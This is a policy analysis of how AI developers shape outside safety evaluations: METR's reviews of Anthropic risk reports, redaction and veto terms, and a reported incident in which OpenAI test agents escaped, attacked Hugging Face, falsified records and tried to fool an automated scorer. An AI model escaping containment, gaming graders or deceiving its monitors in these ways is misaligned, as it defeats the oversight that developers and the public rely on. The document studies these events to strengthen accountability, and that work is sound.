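The claims that outsiders checked held up fairly well, with qualifications that the companies' headlines omitted. The most alarming claim is the hardest to test. Amodei wrote about what a swarm could do if it were more capable and equally misaligned, so if September 2027 passes without a catastrophe, he can reasonably say that the swarm was not capable enough or that safeguards worked. An assessor should treat his forecast as an informed person's opinion and should not give it extra weight because his company was right about Mythos.

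Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) highlights Amodei's remark that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". That choice covers frightening results as well as comforting ones.

### When a warning overstates the danger

An exaggerated warning distorts outside assessments as much as an exaggerated reassurance. If a company overstates the danger of cyberattacks, an evaluator with ten staff might move eight of them to that risk, leaving two to study fraud, biology and everything else. Officials might also block a tool that defenders need. If Mythos Preview had turned out to be ordinary, security teams would have had good reason to ignore the next warning, which might be accurate.

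Some people would rather err towards alarm, because missing a catastrophe is much worse than preparing for one that never comes. That is a good reason to act on a 5% risk, but telling people the risk is 50% stops them from comparing it sensibly with other dangers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines presented AI as a potential catastrophe, while others covered its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This weakens Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, as far as the public is concerned. Legislators and editors have limited time, however,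 and may well drop one subject to take up another. The experiments also didn't test whether people discount a warning that comes from a company with something to sell.

The evidence on how investors respond to these warnings is anecdotal and mixed. One analyst, for example, counted Anthropic's safety work as a strength and its models' misbehaviour as a risk. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can compare how the price moves in the hours after a warning with how it moves after an ordinary product announcement.

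## Who decides what outside risk evaluators may publish?

Outsiders who want to check a company's claims about an unreleased model need the company's help, and the company can attach conditions to it. Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep what they learn secret. The two sides also agree on who may read the draft report, remove passages or stop publication. METR has described such terms in its reports since August 2025, so its accounts of its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the best public record of how the terms work.

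### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before METR could publish it on 7 August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that greater access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

Part of the new access was an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about matters METR could not test itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In a LessWrong comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from the public report: some details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none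 of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The missing wording of OpenAI's answers probably matters most to readers, because a carefully worded truth can mislead about as well as a lie. For example, "nobody deliberately reduced the model's abilities" is a weaker assurance than "nothing in training reduced them". METR had the original answers and could tell which kind of assurance OpenAI had given, but its readers had to trust that METR had read them closely.

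In November, METR explained in a footnote that it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI about its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that developers can reasonably check that outside reports do not reveal their secrets. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

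An informal understanding works only as long as both sides want it to. If METR had concluded that the model was dangerous, partly from reading reasoning that OpenAI had shared in confidence, OpenAI's lawyers could have held METR to the contract. METR could then have published only the findings that relied on public access, such as its measurements of the released model.

OpenAI also influenced how much time METR had. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later and published on 19 November. There is no sign that the bug was deliberate, but evaluators who must repeat their tests in a few days have less time to investigate surprising results, even if nobody edits their report.

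A developer's right to block publication can distort the public record even if every published report is honest. If evaluators publish either exactly what they found or nothing, the veto does not make any individual favourable report less reliable, but it can hide unfavourable ones. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three, and the developers block two of those three reports. The public sees eight reports, one of which describes serious problems, and may conclude that one model in eight has them when the true figure is three in ten. Readers could allow for this if they knew that ten evaluations had taken place. There is no public evidence that a developer has blocked a METR report, but a successful block might not leave any.

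### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which it assessed the risk itself and METR reviewed its reasoning. METR published the first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on 28 October. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

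Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether the stated reasons were sound and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text. METR agreed that the redacted details could help competitors or people who want to misuse the models, and judged that publishing them would have added little to transparency or safety.

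METR asked for a summary of one group of redactions, which concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing behind Opus 4, but it did not publish the figure. METR called these redactions the only ones material to its assessment. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist.

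Having an outside reviewer check a company's deletions is better than having the company vouch for them itself. Readers still can't see what is missing, but a reviewer who has seen it can tell them whether it matters. That assurance is useful only if the reviewer is willing to object, and in this case METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

According to a footnote, an earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had revised its report in response and had settled some points in other ways, and that a few of the remaining issues were new. If so, the private exchange improved the report, as a review should. But the numbers would have been similar if a reviewer had quietly dropped some objections, and readers could see only the final version.

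METR dealt with this problem in its next two reviews by publishing two versions of each. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February, and again as revised on 3 March. METR recommended that readers use the first review and added an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see what it had objected to before Anthropic made corrections.

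METR again agreed the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also wrote that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis. In the full review, METR said it had received five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public report.

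METR was more critical in May. It concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's weaker models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which can matter in a small survey. With 20 respondents, for example, one answer is 5% of the result.

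METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. METR repeated its criticism in the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, so the corrections Anthropic had proposed by then had not removed the main problem.

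In both 2026 reviews, METR supported a weak argument from Anthropic with evidence that the company did not control. This is a sensible way to judge a model that the public has used for weeks, but it would not work for one that a company uses only internally, because the evaluator would have much less outside evidence to use.

### Four companies and no veto

In May 2026 METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the text, which METR called a "meaningful improvement" over earlier agreements, but METR also wrote that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

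Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed. If a fifth had joined and withdrawn after a bad result, the terms would have kept its withdrawal secret, so readers could not have treated its absence as a warning. METR had a reason to offer these terms, because it needed volunteers to try a process with no established template, and a company that expects a public exit to embarrass it may refuse to take part.

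The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a deletion only if it considered the deleted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It also acknowledged that the companies had removed interesting details supporting its main claims without any note in the report. Readers can learn something about one company's habits from a detail too minor to change a finding about the whole industry.

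METR also restrained itself. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected how it designed the exercise and how often it objected to deletions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it considered the claim "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on ability or safety.

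If METR had ranked the four companies, the one in last place would have had good reason to stay away next time. The third would then have been last and had the same incentive to leave. An evaluator that needs all four can keep them by ranking none. But customers and officials would like to know whose monitoring is worst, and without a ranking the worst company loses a reason to improve.

### Softening without being asked

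An evaluator can therefore soften a report even if nobody at the company asks. Suppose an evaluator is considering a paragraph about a company's slow response to a security alert, and rates its value to readers at 3 and next year's access at 100. The evaluator guesses that publishing the paragraph would lower the chance of another invitation from 90% to 85%. That is an expected loss of 5, so the evaluator cuts the paragraph. A central finding worth 40 would stay in even if it lowered the chance by 20 percentage points.

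People rarely calculate like this, but the example suggests that the influence should remove minor criticisms while leaving the main conclusions mostly intact. METR's account fits this pattern. Its statement that "we stand by our claims and conclusions" could be entirely true even if its report left readers with a slightly better impression of the companies than METR itself had.

The practice could also be innocent, since a careful editor cuts claims that are weak and beside the point, whoever they embarrass. It distorts a report only if the editor is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and METR mentions only unflattering ones in its note. A commenter on METR's post concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is plausible for routine cases, though a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims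 needs an evaluator they trust.

METR needs AI companies' cooperation for most of its published tests. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. If METR lost a company's goodwill, it could therefore lose resources for that other work as well as the chance to evaluate the company's models.

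METR's published criticism is the best evidence that it does not soften its main findings much. It told readers that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and had not made its case, and that agents inside four of METR's partners could plausibly begin operating without permission. The criticism did not end the relationships. From mid-August, Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data that METR called "unprecedented". However, METR is unusually well known, and a small, little-known evaluator may have more reason to be careful. Among stock analysts, only the less prestigious got fewer turns to speak on earnings calls after a downgrade.

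Readers of the public reports also can't tell how much METR left out. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and someone who could compare those with the public one would see which criticisms had been removed, and whether by the companies or by METR.

### After the *Frontier Risk Report*

The companies lost their veto in May, but a month later METR again needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its text, this time on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) attached nearly the same footnote as in November, again stating that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

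The text that OpenAI approved included unfavourable findings. METR reported that the model had cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and that none of its estimates of the model's abilities was robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also found the misbehaviour reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's monitoring, but also one that OpenAI would have welcomed. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

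METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked under tighter terms when they each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. This is worse for readers than a visible deletion because they can't tell whether anything is missing. The summary nonetheless disclosed several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

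Anthropic could still block a METR review or redact any part of it in October 2026, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not alter their conclusions after its comments, though they made minor changes, including clarifications and improvements in method. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

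The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

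METR found that Anthropic's deletions in the 2025 review struck a fair balance. In this case, the withheld examples were unfavorable to the company, so leaving them out made its monitoring look better. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone get past it. By the definitions used here, the public version would be distorted even if nobody at Anthropic intended to mislead. Readers learned of the problem because the reviewers could describe the effect of the missing examples without publishing them, and because Anthropic did not use its veto. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but whether readers learn that a company's monitoring is weak should not depend on the company's restraint.

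By November the terms were clearer. METR explained in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but that METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

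Alongside the review, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and METR's staff disagreed on some points.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

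The second reason is serious, though it requires the same deletions as the first. METR had seen the underlying data and could at least tell readers that the deletions had made its estimate less precise. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks, and Anthropic alone would decide what to include in it.

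## How far did OpenAI shape the independent report on the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had mostly concerned harm that might happen. Here, OpenAI's agents had already harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI still had a large say in what outsiders could study and publish. It invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) runs to 91 pages and came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

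### Two days that became six

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening, planning to stay for two days. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the messages. The full copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and arrived late on the final day.

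On 1 August the assessors sent OpenAI a draft in which they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had seen. OpenAI invited them back. They then listed the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant, and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, explaining that collecting everything would take much longer.

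During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gaps in their transcripts with a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 95%, still about three times the earlier coverage.

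The extra days added detail and changed the findings. Cotra (2026) wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day how hard the agents had worked to manipulate the records of their own actions. A report based on the first two visits would have missed this.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, though it was also one of the two models behind the attack and ran about 5% of the agents involved. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen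 credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues worried that such summaries might make the agents look more innocent, or more skilful and better coordinated, than they were. They could not rule out deception by Sol. They also could not run the other model, an internal one responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

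### What OpenAI ruled out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but they excluded the agents' misbehaviour in May and a break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July. In practice, the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July.

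The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

Three other questions from METR's proposal were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder had reported in July that METR considered the origins of an agent's motives, in training as well as deployment, central to such an investigation. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation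 and planned repairs.

### What OpenAI could change in the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about each important redaction, and a statement at the top of the report would show whether they had failed. In the published report, the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they pointed out in the text. The statement is a useful safeguard because readers would learn that something important was missing even if OpenAI refused to let the investigators describe it.

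Some of the redactions concern how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Others cover smaller technical points, such as how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because computing environments had reset. The investigators calculated 7.5%, thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering the estimate. Readers cannot check that reasoning, although the test with 100 random messages gave a consistent result.

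OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues chose the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. They dropped at least one passage because they were not sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

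The investigators could consult the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises, but they wrote much of the report elsewhere. They therefore left a few details unconfirmed, such as whether one agent had carried out an experiment it had been planning.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts on 2, 12 and 20 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and "edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Because the drafts are private, readers cannot tell whether these edits softened any wording or made any finding less prominent.

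METR had already acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May that it depends on strong working relationships with companies. In a footnote to the report on the Hugging Face attack, the investigators added that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions".

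The investigators were worried partly for the public's sake, since the public would know less if a harsh report led every developer to investigate its next incident alone. But if they softened the report for that reason, its readers still lose something, just as they would if the investigators had been protecting their careers.

### What the two reports revealed

OpenAI said little in the first days after the attack. It promised a technical report "for everyone", but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 5 August, while the outsiders were on their second visit, OpenAI staff disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been communicating through unauthorised message boards since May.

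The outside report corrected the public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their test. Most of those that attacked hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting an answer obtained by cheating. Cotra had begun the investigation believing that they wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer admitted in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that its coverage had made the same mistake. The real motive is more worrying than stealing answers, because companies also rely on automated checks to catch misbehaving agents.

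OpenAI had been reading the investigators' drafts for more than three weeks by then, but it kept the simpler explanation in its own report. It wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and had attacked Hugging Face to solve the test. This was partly true, since some agents did look for solutions there. OpenAI also acknowledged elsewhere in the report that agents had tried to deceive the scorer, but someone who read only its version would still have misunderstood the main motive. The investigators could not object beforehand because OpenAI did not show them its report.

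The two reports also appear to conflict over the agents' attempts to tamper with records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some of the recorded results, though only in small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read records other than the transcripts it gave the investigators, but readers cannot check this.

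OpenAI, however, revealed far more about its own failures than the outside investigators could. It disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. After an alert on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. That alert fell within the period OpenAI had set for the investigators, but the list of excluded topics kept them from judging the response. OpenAI also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Platformer, whose writer disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee, pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

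OpenAI's report also omitted the prompt the company had used and the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The report's most specific example of a message was hypothetical. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the report contained essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words.

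Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's blog post said some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the full report said they "could have". OpenAI therefore admitted a mistake in the blog post but only a missed opportunity in the report. It was hardly hiding the admission, since more people probably read the blog post, but a regulator or lawyer quoting the formal report would find the weaker version.

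The investigators, METR and Redwood, could not check some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims. For example, OpenAI reported that the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. That may be right, but the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

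### Critics and defenders

The most persistent criticism is that an investigation on these terms was not independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited the extension from two days to six and the investigators' reliance on AI, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". It quoted Greenblatt's admission that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but the investigators' own report describes the same limits.

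Mother Jones argued in November that a company under investigation should not have the final say on so much of what outsiders examine. OpenAI had already announced assessments by METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview, and Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These terms suggest that OpenAI kept that control after August, although Apollo is due to stay for four months.

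Other critics cared more about what the scope left out. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that agents had established a lasting presence inside OpenAI after 12 July, but argued that public evidence could not rule it out. OpenAI's fairly short account is the main source on the break-in of 19 July, and the outside investigators saw no transcripts from the break-in.

The question of a broader pattern was also open. Willison compiled a timeline of a separate episode in which agents, apparently OpenAI's, posted links on public wikis in May and June. They made about 13,000 edits in roughly a week on one dormant German site for developers. Almost all of this happened before the period the investigators could examine.

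The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI helped the investigators fill the gaps in their first draft. Before the second visit, the investigators had offered to publish that draft with its gaps. OpenAI instead invited them back twice, raised the speed at which they could process data from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and supplied the transcripts that exposed the tampering. A company set on hiding the worst would probably not have done this. Wijk and colleagues found the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed forthcoming, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Still, each extra visit depended on OpenAI's permission, and a company with more to hide could have ended their access after two days.

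Cotra's personal post shows that OpenAI's terms did not stop an investigator from speaking freely afterwards. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The report's summary contains nothing so stark. This difference is weak evidence that OpenAI's comments softened the report, because Cotra stressed that the opinion did not represent METR or the other investigators, and the seven questions did not ask for judgements about the future. The main facts in the post match those in the report.

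### Did OpenAI's influence distort the findings?

The four questions for judging a case are whether the statements are true, whether readers can see the selection, whether the assessor could have said otherwise without penalty, and whether anyone disclosed the influence. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's influence made any statement in the outside report false, so the table covers the other three questions.

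| Influence | Can readers see what is missing? | Could the investigators have done otherwise? | Did the report disclose it? | Distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Yes | Not under the agreement | Yes, on the first page | No, but it leaves the 19 July break-in without outside scrutiny |
| Excluded topics and added question | Yes | Not under the agreement | Yes | Yes, mildly, on why the agents misbehaved |
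| OpenAI's choice of transcripts | Yes | They asked for more and eventually got most of it | Yes, in detail | In the early drafts, but little in the final report |
| Redactions | Partly | They could flag important ones | Yes | No sign of it |
| Thirty-excerpt limit | Mostly, since they marked paraphrases | They chose the thirty | Yes, with both numbers | No |
| Edits to emphasis and tone | No | Unclear | Only in general terms | Impossible to tell |
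| Fear of deterring future invitations | No | By their account, it affected some choices | Only in general terms | Impossible to tell |
| Reliance on OpenAI's model for analysis | Partly | Not in the time they had | Yes, at length | Possible, in either direction |

Excluding these topics made the report's explanation lopsided. In answer to OpenAI's added question, Wijk and colleagues reported that an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets could not be broken into in the intended way, and that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this, since 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training, and the investigators could not examine that.

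The outside report therefore explains how a flawed test, which OpenAI had not designed, contributed to the attack, but it cannot explain how OpenAI's own training contributed. OpenAI may have added its question simply because other companies use the same test, and it described its training problems openly in its own report. But someone who relied only on the independent report would miss the part of the explanation for which OpenAI was responsible.

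OpenAI added to the problem in its own report by calling the work "an independent review of model behavior" and "an independent report" without mentioning in those passages that it had set the scope and could redact the text. The investigators were much more candid about OpenAI's role.

The edits are the most important influence that outsiders cannot judge. If OpenAI's comments on tone led the investigators to replace "agents tried to deceive their overseers" with "agents tried to deceive the automated scorer", the report improved, because the evidence pointed to the scorer. If the comments had led them to move the tampering from the opening summary to an appendix, every fact would have survived but most readers would have missed it. The tampering is in the opening summary, so OpenAI did not bury the most alarming discovery, but smaller changes of emphasis could have made the report better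 or worse. METR solved this problem in March by publishing both the original and revised versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. It could do the same here by releasing the draft of 19 August with OpenAI's redactions applied.

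## Which rules would protect outside assessments?

OpenAI's influence over the Hugging Face report came from a private agreement, and another company could have offered stricter terms or none. In the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators argued, partly in public, over what such agreements should contain.

### From an essay to an accord

Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay calling for a slowdown that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence", though laboratories could still protect sensitive information. The phrases "without editorial control" and "editorial independence" left unclear how much a company could delete. A company that can no longer approve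 or change a report can still remove most of the evidence if it decides what counts as secret.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of twelve research organisations that assess AI. The signatories, who later numbered over 200, asked for at least five things:

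1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may delete only what would harm its critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and it has limited time to do so.
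4. Companies do not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on staying funded after reaching them.
5. Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and talk to staff one to one.

Many signatories run or work for evaluators, who would benefit from these terms, but they also know best where earlier agreements fell short.

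In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work.

### What the companies asked for in private

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. By 8 October Anthropic's position had softened, at least towards some evaluators.

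The sources were anonymous, but the companies confirmed part of the story in their replies. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. Yet only four months earlier, its communications and legal staff had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

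On 14 October METR proposed terms of its own, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, which CNA described in a Reuters report.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
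| Who is in it | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Nobody named | Six METR employees |
| What they see | Material for a narrow investigation | More information than the first tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Can Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Can Anthropic redact? | Yes, since it must approve the text | Yes | Yes, on narrowly defined grounds |
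| Can the evaluator object in public? | No such right announced | Yes | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed |

The METR employees have company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, and that it compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. The similarity is only partial, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that METR said its report would describe the limits of its work.

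The first tier has a weakness that the others lack, because a new evaluator earns its independence by writing reports that the company can block. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic says newcomers need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship, which is reasonable. It could reduce the pressure on evaluators to please it by publishing in advance what they must do to move up.

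Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is harder to classify. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

### OpenAI's November terms

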